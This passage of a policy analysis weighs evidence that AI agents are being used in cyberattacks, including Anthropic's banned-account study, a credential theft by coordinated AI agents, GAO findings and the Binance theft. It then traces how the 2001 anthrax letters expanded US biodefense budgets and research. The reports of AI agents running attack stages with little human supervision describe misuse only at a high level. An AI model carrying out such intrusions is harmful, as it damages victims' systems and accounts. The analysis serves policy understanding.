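Better detection could in principle explain the whole rise in the share of riskier accounts. If Anthropic caught 50 low-risk accounts and 25 riskier ones in the first six months, the riskier accounts would make up 33 percent. If it then improved its tools for finding dangerous users and caught 50 low-risk accounts and 64 riskier ones in the next six months, the share would rise to 56 percent, even if no attacker had changed behavior. The study has some evidence against such a simple explanation, because activity also shifted toward work that people do after breaking into a network.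 But better detection might have found more of that work too.

Banned accounts are also a poor sample of attackers. They include only people who used Claude, were caught and left enough evidence to classify. Someone who runs a downloadable model on a private computer will never appear in Anthropic's records, and the most careful users of Claude may not appear either. A rising share of risky accounts among those banned therefore doesn't establish the study's first headline finding, that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing.

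Most of these accounts were not running attacks like the espionage campaign. About two thirds (560) used the model to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, used it to move through a victim's network after a break-in. So for most of the year the study covers, even the attackers Anthropic caught and could describe in detail mainly used AI to prepare for attacks. The AI-run attacks in the threat reports are extreme cases within this group.

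### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported

Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a similar case in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on September 8. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that an attacker seeking money used several AI agents working together to obtain thousands of third parties' login credentials. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw the campaign in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

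This is useful evidence because Anthropic is no longer the only company to have described such an attack. Google's reports also cover the misuse of other companies' models, as well as Gemini. However, a count of stolen credentials is a poor measure of damage, since many may have been worthless or belonged to the same few organizations.

Google had come to see the threat as more serious by November 16, when it subtitled the next edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

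Microsoft's evidence is more general. In its annual report in October, Microsoft warned that AI was speeding up attacks and making advanced techniques easier to use, and it described the automation of ransomware attacks (Geller, 2026, *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks*). Microsoft and Google both sell security products, so they gain when customers worry about such attacks, but they also have unusually good information about them.

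OpenAI's reports from the second half of 2026 add little to the list of intrusions. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a propaganda effort that seems to have reached only small audiences. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers fake journalists and a fake think tank used by Russian and Iranian operations. Each developer decides which cases to investigate and publish, so these reports don't show that intruders avoid OpenAI's models. The list of known AI-run attacks depends heavily on Anthropic's willingness to describe them.

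### How the GAO summarized the evidence

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published an assessment titled *AI and Cybersecurity* on November 20, 2026. It draws on literature, agency documents, interviews and a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. One emerging trend it lists is the use of AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with minimal human input. More broadly, it concludes that AI has magnified the reach and impact of traditional attacks.

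The two incidents in the GAO's summary are less dramatic than Anthropic's cases. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into poorly protected devices. In June, investigators found that attackers had used AI agents to test malware against security products in a laboratory. The GAO, Congress's auditor, took both of these leading examples from industry reporting, so it was relying on companies, as the House committee had done a year earlier.

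The GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defense. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reached much the same view and expected attackers to benefit more than defenders in the near term. Without an agreed measure, nobody can say how much the threat has grown, so it is difficult for budget officials to decide how much to spend on defense. They may end up relying on a vivid case where they would normally use statistics.

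Earlier in the year, the International AI Safety Report 2026 said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks by themselves, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. They lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding is now partly out of date, since some of the agents in the September cases worked against several victims for hours or days with little supervision. But people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, so these attacks weren't fully autonomous either.

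### The Binance theft

Unlike these cases, the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, gave the public a single large loss to react to. On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in bitcoin and other digital currency within minutes. Condon (2026), in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, reports that the FBI blamed North Korea two days later and named the same group it held responsible for a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The victim confirmed the loss and a government agency named a culprit, neither of which had happened publicly in the 2025 espionage case.

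The role of AI is much less clear. Commentators linked the theft to AI before Binance had published any findings. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted one of them the day after the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, then told Yahoo Finance that AI was "just making hacking so much easier now". The remark was about hacking in general, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented it as blaming AI for the breach. Zhao also has a reason to favor that explanation, because a powerful new technology sounds like a better excuse than weak security.

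In Binance's own account, published on November 3, AI played a small part. The company traced the intrusion back to June and described a fake job interview and tampered software (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). On October 20, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools while trying to reach two more engineers' computers.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only new element was this tool, which belonged to Binance, and that none of the other steps required an AI model. The hackers could still have used one to help with the fake interview or the software without leaving a trace. But nothing in Binance's account suggests that an AI agent carried out most of the technical work, so on present evidence the theft was not an AI-run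 attack.

The cases with the best evidence of AI involvement have few visible losses, and there is little evidence that AI was involved in the one enormous loss. Funders may not care much about the difference. 24/7 Wall St. predicted that a breach of this size would unlock emergency security budgets and give regulators an argument for stricter oversight of AI-assisted crime. The loss was less painful for the public than the headline figure suggests, because Binance said it already held enough of the stolen currencies to cover 90 percent of the missing assets and promised to reimburse its customers in full.

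## How did the 2001 anthrax letters unlock biodefense budgets?

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Anthrax Letters*, the letters to the New York Post and the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw were postmarked September 18, one week after the attacks on New York and Washington. Those to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy were postmarked October 9 and held a more potent form of anthrax. Doctors identified 22 cases between October 4 and November 20, and five patients died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

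The letters made few people ill, but they reached Congress. Roll Call's *Pharmaceuticals*, published ten years later, reports that the Senate's Hart office building stayed closed for three months and that hundreds of congressional aides were prescribed the antibiotic Cipro. The Justice Department later concluded that the sole culprit was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the government's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, who committed suicide before his planned arrest. But nobody had identified the sender when officials drew up the first budgets after the attacks.

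### Spending before the letters

The United States already had a small biodefense program before the 2001 letters, and an earlier attack had helped to start it. *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (Clarke, 1999), written from the White House, traced official interest partly to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and also tried and failed to carry out biological attacks. In 1998, President Bill Clinton launched the first national effort to defend against biological weapons.

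The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran most of the civilian biodefense work. It had $297 million for bioterrorism in fiscal 2001, according to HHS's *Additional $1.5 Billion Proposed to Combat Bioterrorism* (2001). The Bush administration originally asked for $345 million for fiscal 2002, which began on October 1, 2001. Miller reported in *Bush to Request Big Spending Push on Bioterrorism* that Congress and the White House budget office had cut many of Clinton's requests, and that Congress had remained skeptical.

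### The emergency money

The first calls for more money came after September 11 but before anyone had diagnosed anthrax. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Bill Frist, a Republican and a doctor, wanted President George W. Bush to fund a bioterrorism law that Congress had passed in 2000. According to California Healthline's *Kennedy, Frist Ask Bush to Fund 2000 Bioterrorism Law*, Kennedy asked for up to $1 billion.

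On October 3, HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson told a Senate subcommittee that the department needed about $800 million. Senators Kennedy and Frist, a bipartisan pair, proposed adding $1.4 billion to the roughly $350 million in the administration's regular request, according to KFF Health News' *Thompson Tells Senate Committee United States Not Fully Prepared for Bioterrorism*. Another bipartisan pair of senators proposed a similar plan for $1.6 billion. Holman's *Biological terrorism ready or not* reports that at the same hearing, Robert Byrd, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, asked Thompson, "How much money do you need?" after learning that West Virginia had no specialist to track outbreaks.

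Doctors identified the first anthrax case the next day. On October 17, with one person dead and several infected, the administration requested an additional $1.5 billion for HHS. CBS News' *Preparing a Nation for Bioterrorism* described "a new sense of urgency". The largest items were $643 million for the national stockpile of medicines and $509 million for smallpox vaccine. The request was part of a $20 billion government-wide package. According to the White House budget office's letter to the president (OMB, 2001), the money came from a $40 billion emergency fund that Congress had created after September 11.

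Congress provided even more than requested. Bush signed the bioterrorism appropriation on January 10, 2002, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. HHS then expected to spend $2.9 billion on bioterrorism preparedness in fiscal 2002, almost ten times the 2001 figure, according to its *Bioterror Funding Provides Blueprint* (2002). That was about $1 billion more than October's regular and emergency requests combined.

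### The jump in research

Most of the emergency money went to medicines, vaccines, and state and local health departments. The research money came a year later, and most of it went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency.

*A race for new therapies, diagnostics, vaccines* reported a speech in which Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said biodefense spending was between $50 million and $75 million in 2000 and 2001. A supplement of about $155 million followed in 2002, and the president's budget for 2003 proposed $1.7 billion. Fauci called this the largest single increase for any discipline, disease or institute in NIH's history.

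CIDRAP News' *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending* (2002) broke that proposal down into $977 million for research, $521 million for facilities and physical security, and $250 million to buy anthrax vaccine.

NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) lists the institute's actual biodefense spending as $33 million in fiscal 2000, $42 million in 2001 and $187 million in 2002. In 2003 it reached $1.16 billion, and Congress put another $371 million for biodefense into NIH's buildings account, for a total of about $1.53 billion. The figures for 2000 and 2001 are lower than Fauci's, but he was giving round numbers in a speech and may have included work elsewhere in NIH, since HHS (2004) put all of NIH's biodefense research at $53 million in 2001.

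The government gave two very different growth rates for biodefense spending in the 2003 budget. The White House's *Defending Against Biological Terrorism* (2002) advertised $5.9 billion for biodefense across the government, an increase of 319 percent. In the same week, HHS described its own request for $4.3 billion as an increase of 45 percent. HHS accounted for most of the federal total, so its narrower scope explains little of the gap between the two percentages.

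The main reason is that the White House compared its request with $1.4 billion for 2002, which left out $3.7 billion in emergency money that Miller listed separately. With that money included, the 2002 total was $5.1 billion and the proposed increase was about 16 percent, so most of the growth in the federal total had already come from the emergency appropriation. The 2003 budget turned a one-time sum into regular spending and moved much of it into research. Under that proposal, NIH's bioterrorism money would rise from $274 million to about $1.75 billion, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would get 29 percent less, largely because it had already made its big purchases for the stockpile.

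### Project BioShield

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases such as smallpox, because they might never have a customer unless there was an attack. Project BioShield offered them a guaranteed buyer for finished products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, the government could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery, promising to buy a set quantity at a set price. Under the original rules, it paid only when the product met the requirements and reached the national stockpile, so the company still bore the risk that development would fail.

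Bush asked for $6 billion for Project BioShield in February 2003, according to *Bush Budget Request Includes $6 Billion for Project BioShield* (2003). Congress usually authorizes a program before funding it, but it appropriated $5.593 billion for BioShield on October 1, 2003, and did not pass the Project BioShield Act, which set the rules for spending the money, until July 2004.

The $5.6 billion was a ten-year reserve. HHS could commit up to $890 million of it in fiscal 2004 and up to $3.418 billion in total by the end of fiscal 2008. The remaining $2.175 billion became available in 2009. Tables of federal spending usually list these sums in the years when Congress released them, so spending looks unusually high in 2004, 2005 and 2009 even though the government spent the money later or not at all.

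### Requests and yearly totals

The administration got most of the money it requested, and in the first year it got more than it requested. The 2003 government-wide and HHS totals in the right-hand column below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). Its definitions differ slightly from the administration's, so the small gaps in those two rows mean little.

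| Budget | Requested | Provided |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, fiscal 2002 | $345 million before the attacks, $1.9 billion by October 17 | $2.9 billion |
| HHS, fiscal 2003 | $4.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| NIH and NIAID biodefense, fiscal 2003 | $1.75 billion | $1.53 billion |
| Whole government, fiscal 2003 | $5.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Project BioShield, ten years | $6 billion | $5.6 billion |

Two counts of biodefense spending together cover 2001 to 2014. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, included military programs and money for the Postal Service. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson counted only programs that protect civilians and combined their first five years into one figure. Both counts include BioShield.

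| Fiscal year | Military and civilian ($ billions) | Civilian only ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.33 | 24.37 for 2001–2005 |
| 2002 | 4.97 | |
| 2003 | 5.60 | |
| 2004 | 7.21 | |
| 2005 | 9.51 | |
| 2006 | 6.72 | 5.84 |
| 2007 | 6.22 (estimate) | 5.49 |
| 2008 | 6.77 (request) | 5.46 |
| 2009 | | 8.18 |
| 2010 | | 5.65 |
| 2011 | | 5.73 |
| 2012 | | 5.56 |
| 2013 | | 5.86 (estimate) |
| 2014 | | 6.69 (request) |

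For 2001 to 2005, the broader count totals $28.6 billion, $4.2 billion more than the civilian count. Defense Department programs that Sell and Watson left out account for about $3 billion of the gap, and postal money accounts for nearly $1.3 billion. Smaller differences roughly cancel out.

The broader count probably overstates spending before the attacks, because it includes $175 million for the Postal Service in fiscal 2001, which ended four days before the first anthrax diagnosis. That money most likely paid for the response to the letters and was counted in fiscal 2001 because it came from the emergency fund, which Congress had created that fiscal year. Without the $175 million, the 2001 total was about $1.15 billion.

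Estimates of how much the budget grew depend heavily on the figure chosen for 2001. HHS claimed in 2004 that federal investment in biodefense had risen 17-fold, but this compared $294 million for HHS alone with $5.2 billion for HHS and the new Department of Homeland Security together, including BioShield. For HHS alone, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's figures show roughly an elevenfold increase by 2004. CSBA's *Avoiding the Plague*, which used a wider definition of biodefense, put total spending in 2007 at about $8 billion, or about 4.3 times the level before September 11 after adjusting for inflation.

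### Why the money could move so fast

Much of what Thompson wanted in October 2001 had been circulating as proposals "for a few years", according to KFF Health News' *HHS Working ‘Literally Around the Clock’ to Strengthen Public Health System*. HHS already had a medicine stockpile and a preparedness program in 122 cities. In July 2001, Thompson had appointed Scott Lillibridge, a physician, to lead the department's work on bioterrorism. A manufacturer was already working on a new smallpox vaccine, so the government could pay for more doses and earlier delivery without designing a program first. In Kingdon's terms, a workable solution already existed when the problem got attention.

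NIAID was also ready to receive money, although its plans were less complete. It had supported 36 biodefense research grants in 1997 and 95 in 2001, and it had an established system for choosing among applicants. But the expert panels that shaped its biodefense strategy began meeting only in February 2002, after the administration had announced the large increase. For research, having a trusted agency seems to have mattered more than having a finished plan.

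NIH's budget was already growing quickly. Agres reported in *Bioterrorism Projects Boost US Research Budget* that the 2003 request would complete a plan to double it in the five years from 1998. Bioterrorism accounted for about 40 percent of the $3.7 billion increase proposed for 2003. Congress had been giving NIH large increases for several years, so another was easier to justify than it would have been for an agency with a flat budget.

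Biodefense spending also met little partisan resistance. The competing proposals of October 2001 each had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor and asked for more than the administration did. Congress had already agreed to spend the $40 billion in the emergency fund, so officials didn't have to find savings elsewhere to pay for medicines.

### How much was due to the letters?

September 11 and the anthrax letters together count as a trigger. The administration had asked for only a modest increase in biodefense funding before the attacks and decided on the large increases afterwards. NIAID wrote in 2005 that both had prompted the administration to increase biodefense research dramatically. The Congressional Research Service's *Bioterrorism* (2002) also named both as the reason policymakers had turned to public health preparedness.

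The increase was also far above the trend. HHS's original biodefense request for 2002 was 16 percent higher than its 2001 budget. Another 16 percent rise would have brought the budget to about $400 million in 2003, a tenth of what HHS received. NIAID's biodefense budget had grown by 27 percent in 2001, and at that rate it would have reached $68 million in 2003 instead of more than $1 billion.

It is unclear whether all the research money was new. NIAID insisted that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without the biodefense money. But the plan to double NIH's budget implied a total of about $27.3 billion that year, and the biodefense money counted toward it. NIAID was right if Congress would otherwise have missed that target, but if Congress would have met it anyway, some of the $1.5 billion replaced increases for other research. NIAID also acknowledged that studies of pathogens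 such as anthrax and plague had moved from general microbiology funds to the biodefense budget, so at least a little of the growth was relabelling. Relabelling cannot explain most of the growth, because the institute's total budget rose from $2.34 billion to $3.61 billion in a single year.

The main difficulty is separating the effect of the letters from that of September 11. The October 3 hearing allows a rough estimate for the emergency money, because it took place after September 11 but before the first anthrax diagnosis. Thompson wanted about $800 million, and Kennedy and Frist wanted to add $1.4 billion to the regular request. HHS eventually got about $2.6 billion more than that regular request. If Thompson's figure was also an addition to it, politicians had proposed between 30 and 55 percent of the increase before anyone diagnosed anthrax. The letters might explain the remaining $1.2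 billion to $1.8 billion.

This estimate could be too low or too high. Without the letters, Congress might have lost interest and cut the proposals, as it had cut Clinton's, in which case the letters had a larger effect than estimated. But the proposals might also have kept growing after September 11 without any anthrax. Frist had already told the hearing that Osama bin Laden described acquiring biological weapons as a religious duty.

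Some items are easier to assign. The Postal Service's money was almost certainly a response to the letters, since anthrax had traveled through its sorting system. The money for smallpox vaccine probably was not, since the letters did not contain smallpox and Thompson had told the hearing on October 3 that HHS had just moved up the delivery of 40 million doses from 2005 to 2002.

The evidence that the letters drove spending is stronger for research. NIH research was not among the main items in the October emergency request. When the White House asked for the large increase in February, it wrote that responding to the letters had revealed "major inadequacies" in the medical tools available. A senior official told Miller that the letters had been "a slingshot" compared with the full destructive potential of biological warfare. However, CIDRAP News' *Bush proposes five-fold rise in NIH bioterrorism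 research for 2003* (2002) reported Thompson as saying that NIH's leaders had recommended more bioterrorism research after September 11, which could mean the weeks before the letters or the whole period after that date.

September 11 alone could clearly produce a budget increase as large as the one for biodefense, although it didn't do so for every domestic security program. According to Miller, the 2003 request raised money for emergency responders about twelvefold, from $291 million to $3.5 billion, but money for border security by only 22 percent. The whole domestic security budget roughly doubled, while biodefense rose about fourfold on the White House's figures.

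Each attack most plausibly increased the spending that followed the other. September 11 led to the emergency fund and made mass-casualty terrorism believable, while the letters focused attention on biological weapons. If the same letters had arrived in 1999, officials might have treated them mainly as a murder case. Without the letters, HHS would probably still have received a large increase, but NIAID's research would very likely have expanded less. The evidence doesn't support crediting the anthrax letters alone with the whole biodefense budget.

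The link between the letters and later laws is weaker. Roll Call credited the letters with four laws, including the BioShield law of 2004 and two passed in 2006. By then Congress was also reacting to the invasion of Iraq, fear of a flu pandemic and the failings of its own earlier program.

### How long the increase lasted

Spending did not return to its level before the letters during the period these counts cover. Excluding BioShield, civilian biodefense received about $5.84 billion in 2006 and an estimated $5.86 billion in 2013, and its funding stayed between $5.4 billion and $6.1 billion in the intervening years. The United States had no comparable biological attack in that time. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) described 16 years of support from both parties, under Bush and Barack Obama.

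A steady dollar total still buys a little less each year because prices rise. The total also isn't all for biodefense. Sell and Watson classified only $13.9 billion of the $78.8 billion for 2001 to 2014 as strictly biodefense, and that share fell from 26 percent in the first five years to about 9 percent by 2013. The rest went to programs that also had other goals, such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease. Those other goals probably helped the budget last, since a hospital program can find supporters even when nobody is worried about anthrax.

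Some of the original programs shrank well before the total did. The 2014 request for CDC's work on state and local preparedness was 30 percent below actual spending in 2002, and the request for the hospital program was 46 percent below its original level in 2006. According to Roll Call, by 2011 Congress and the administration had also cancelled about $1.5 billion of the BioShield reserve or moved it to other health programs, including pandemic flu response.

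## What did the biodefense money buy, and did it displace other research?

Most of the money strictly for biodefense paid for protection against a few diseases that officials thought terrorists might use. In March 2002, NIAID (2002) published a research agenda for the six diseases in the CDC's top category: anthrax, smallpox, plague, tularemia, botulism and viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. The CDC chose them because they kill or seriously sicken people, spread fairly easily, could cause panic or require special preparation. The number of people who normally caught a disease was not a criterion, so the list included smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980.

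Purchases were even more concentrated. *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec 2013) reported that HHS had signed 11 BioShield contracts worth $2.7 billion in eight years. Anthrax vaccines and antitoxins made up 44 percent of the purchases, and smallpox vaccines and drugs 36 percent. Most of the rest was for botulism, and 2 percent was for radiation injuries. The Department of Homeland Security had identified 15 agents as serious threats, but HHS had bought products for only four of them. Kadlec had been a biodefense adviser in the Bush White House, and the biotechnology industry's trade association paid for the study, so its praise for the program deserves some caution. However, these figures came from the agency that ran the purchases.

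Anthrax was an obvious priority after the letters. The case for defending against smallpox rested on intelligence suggesting that Iraq, Russia and North Korea might hold the virus. The anthrax attack also led to heavy spending on smallpox defense, partly because officials already feared smallpox and knew that a vaccine could stop it.

### The VaxGen contract

The largest early BioShield contract produced no vaccine. In November 2004, HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small California company that had never licensed a vaccine, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. That was more than a third of the value of the BioShield contracts awarded in the program's first few years, according to Congressional Research Service figures.

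The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months, and NIAID wanted one that needed no more than three. But VaxGen's product was at an early stage, and NIAID was still paying the company to develop it. HHS officials later told auditors that they had felt an urgent need to show the public that a better vaccine was coming. They had put the chance of success at 80 to 90 percent without any objective test of how far the product had advanced, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007).

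VaxGen's contract required 25 million doses within two years, which GAO considered unrealistic even for a large manufacturer. VaxGen's managers signed it knowing their chances were limited. Neither side knew what evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine, because the FDA had not yet worked that out.

The vaccine was unstable, and the FDA refused to let VaxGen start a clinical trial in time to meet the contract's deadline. HHS canceled the contract on December 19, 2006, as CIDRAP News' *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported. Because BioShield generally paid on delivery, the government had spent only $1.5 million of the $877.5 million. The greater loss was time, since the country still depended on BioThrax five years after the letters. BioThrax doses worth more than $12 million had expired in the national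 stockpile, and GAO warned that future losses could exceed $100 million a year unless HHS shared its stock with the military, which used the vaccine regularly.

BioShield had guaranteed a buyer but had not paid for the long and risky work of developing a promising vaccine into one that a factory could make reliably. On the day HHS canceled the contract, Bush signed a law creating a new agency to fund that work. Sudden funding cannot always produce a vaccine quickly. In 2001, HHS could quickly buy more of a smallpox vaccine that a manufacturer was already developing, but three years later a much larger sum could not make VaxGen's vaccine ready.

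### The new laboratories

Some research on dangerous diseases requires a laboratory at biosafety level 4, the highest level, where scientists wear sealed suits and breathe piped-in air. NIAID paid for two large national laboratories with this kind of space, in Boston and in Galveston, Texas, and for a network of smaller regional laboratories. By April 2004, NIH had announced plans to expand its level 4 space twentyfold, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*. Nobody had assessed how much the country needed. NIAID's deputy director at the time admitted he could not say whether the right increase was sixfold or a hundredfold.

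In October 2002, Fauci, NIAID's director, set an equally ambitious target for products. He said that within ten years the institute would produce a vaccine, a drug and an additional treatment for each of about two dozen diseases. Six years later, no company was manufacturing any of these products commercially, though a safer smallpox vaccine was close. Six years is short for drug development, but many experts had thought the target unrealistic from the start.

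### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, the journal *Science* published an open letter to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, that accused the agency of letting biodefense crowd out other research by taking its money or staff. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, organized the letter, and 758 scientists signed it, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. All of them had received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology (the study of fungi) or had helped award them.

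Ebright had searched an NIH database for grants approved before and after the policy change. The first three columns below give the letter's categories and counts. The last column adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter.

| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | About 17 times as many |
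| Model microorganisms, used to study basic biology | 490 | 289 | Down 32 percent |
| Other disease-causing microorganisms | 627 | 457 | Down 16 percent |

Without the adjustment, the two declines are 41 and 27 percent, the figures the signatories used. They also described the rise in bioweapon grants as 1,500 percent, but the count had risen fifteenfold, an increase of about 1,400 percent.

The signatories called the shift "a misdirection of NIH priorities". Bonnie Bassler, a Princeton microbiologist who signed, said the anthrax attacks had killed five, while malaria, cholera and other infections killed enormous numbers of people every year. UCSF (2005) reported that the signatories were especially worried about research on tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia.

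Bassler's comparison is fair for ordinary years, but the case for biodefense depended on the risk of a much larger attack than any that had happened. The Washington Post made roughly this objection in an editorial, saying the microbiologists had failed to take in what security officials believed about al Qaeda, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005). Neither the deaths in past attacks nor the opinions of security officials, who rarely publish their evidence, are enough to determine how much to spend on a possible catastrophe.

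The signatories wanted to protect existing funding for basic microbiology and also secure it a share of the new biodefense money. In the letter, they asked for new programs in basic microbiology, a broader definition of biodefense that would include such research, and the same expert panels to judge both biodefense and basic microbiology applications.

### NIAID's reply

In a detailed reply published two weeks later, NIAID argued that the biodefense money was new and that the administration had already decided to give it to some agency. If NIH had not received it, NIAID said, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would have, and might not have involved university microbiologists. Fauci added that those departments would have spent it without NIH's usual grant review.

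NIAID also criticized Ebright's method. He counted grants reviewed by four of NIH's expert panels, but the number of panels reviewing NIAID's applications in bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004. A grant that moved to a panel outside the four would look like a lost grant. NIAID added that, in a search of project summaries, a grant that mentioned plague only in passing could be counted as a study of the bacterium that causes it.

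These objections are serious, though the unequal periods matter less because the declines remain after adjustment. Data from four panels can't show whether basic bacteriology shrank or moved elsewhere. The letter did establish that bioweapon grants had risen steeply. Stray mentions can't plausibly explain a fifteenfold increase, and NIAID's own figures show a similar change.

NIAID's figures for its research project grants, which fund specific studies, cover the whole institute.

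| Fiscal year | Biodefense grants | Other grants | Spending on other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Not listed | 2,448 | $727 million |
| 2001 | 95 | 3,242 | $1,324 million |
| 2003 | 491 | 3,478 | $1,483 million |
| 2004 | 741 | 3,376 | $1,565 million |
| 2005 (estimate) | 887 | 3,280 | $1,622 million |

The number of non-biodefense grants was higher in 2004 than in 2001, and spending on them had risen by 18 percent. NIAID blamed the small fall after 2003 on rising costs and slower budget growth. The institute's total budget for non-biodefense work rose by 52 percent between 2000 and 2005, which is strong evidence that biodefense had not used up the money for other research.

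But the table does not resolve the complaint about basic bacteriology, because NIAID also pays for research on AIDS, malaria, allergies and the immune system, and growth in those fields could hide a decline in bacterial genetics. The reply included a graph showing that grants for bacterial physiology rose sharply after the biodefense money arrived, but that total included biodefense grants, and the signatories were asking about the rest. NIAID had the records to count the other grants separately, which would have largely settled the question.

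The two sides also seem to have counted different things. Ebright counted awards. NIAID made 845 awards outside biodefense in 2004 but listed 3,376 grants for that year, so its table apparently includes grants from earlier years that it was still paying. A drop in new awards would show up in such a table only gradually, as older grants ended.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as biodefense. By 2005, NIAID's priority list had grown to more than 50 organisms, including influenza, *Salmonella* and drug-resistant tuberculosis. NIAID said its tuberculosis funding had more than doubled between 2000 and 2004 and its *Salmonella* funding had almost quadrupled, partly because of biodefense money. These increases weaken the signatories' example of tuberculosis, but they didn't help scientists who used harmless bacteria to study how cells work, whose grants had fallen most in Ebright's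 count.

In 2004, NIAID funded 25.9 percent of biodefense applications and 23.5 percent of the others. The similar rates suggest that biodefense applicants did not have a much easier time getting funded that year. NIAID gave no rates for other years, so its figures do not show whether other applicants' chances had fallen since 2001.

NIAID's argument about other agencies is believable, since the administration wanted the money spent on biodefense and had other departments that could spend it. Scientific American also quoted an anonymous scientist who said that Fauci had accepted the unrealistic product targets to keep the work from going to those departments. But the argument is relevant only to whether NIH should have refused the money. Once NIH had the money, it could still choose how broadly to define biodefense, which was one of the things the signatories wanted changed.

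### A documented diversion

Fauci himself described one transfer of money from ordinary research to biodefense. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reported that the White House budget office had told NIAID to buy 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. Fauci arranged for an extra $250 million to pay for them, but Congress removed the money because it did not think a research agency should be buying vaccines. NIAID was still under instruction to buy the doses.

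NIAID spread the cost, by then $233 million, over fiscal 2003 and 2004. Half of the 2003 share came from the biodefense budget and half from AIDS and other research. If the cost was split evenly between the two years, research outside biodefense lost about $58 million in 2003, or 2.4 percent of its NIAID budget that year. To find the money, the institute shortened grants by six months.

The loss was small compared with the growth in NIAID's other research that year, and Fauci said that it would not happen again. But Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher, said that almost everyone with a NIAID grant was affected, and AIDS researchers got two members of Congress to protest. The episode contradicts NIAID's published 2005 reply that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other important research on infectious diseases, although, strictly speaking, an underfunded purchase caused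 the diversion.

Money can also draw people away from a field without cutting its budget. Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* described Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin who studied how bacteria sense oxygen. Funding for that work was scarce, and Kiley was wondering whether to move to biodefense. NIAID answered concerns about such moves by saying that scientists who switched would still add to knowledge of infectious disease. Neither side counted how many scientists switched.

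The evidence suggests that most of the biodefense money added to infectious disease research. Crowding out did happen in the vaccine purchase, and it probably happened to some extent in basic bacteriology, although Ebright's numbers don't prove it. Alignment researchers could face a similar choice if money for research on AI misuse grows quickly.

### What the 88 percent figure measures

Fauci had promised from the beginning that biodefense research would help against natural diseases. The statistic that seems to support this best comes from Sell and Watson, who found that $5.86 billion (88 percent) of the $6.69 billion civilian biodefense budget for fiscal 2014 was for programs that also had other goals. The remaining $835 million was for programs solely for biodefense.

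Sell and Watson sorted whole programs by their stated goals. They counted all of a program's money in the 88 percent if at least one major part of the program was for biodefense and it also had another goal. A $100 million program that spent $95 million on anthrax and $5 million on influenza would count as $100 million with multiple goals. They put NIAID's entire biodefense research program in this group because some of its basic research could apply to other diseases. The group also included military teams that respond to disasters.

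The figure therefore shows how much money was in programs that could have helped in other ways, not how much they did. It also describes a budget request, so some of the money might never have been spent. And it can miss benefits, such as those of a safer smallpox vaccine, which belongs in the strictly biodefense group but turned out to be useful against another disease.

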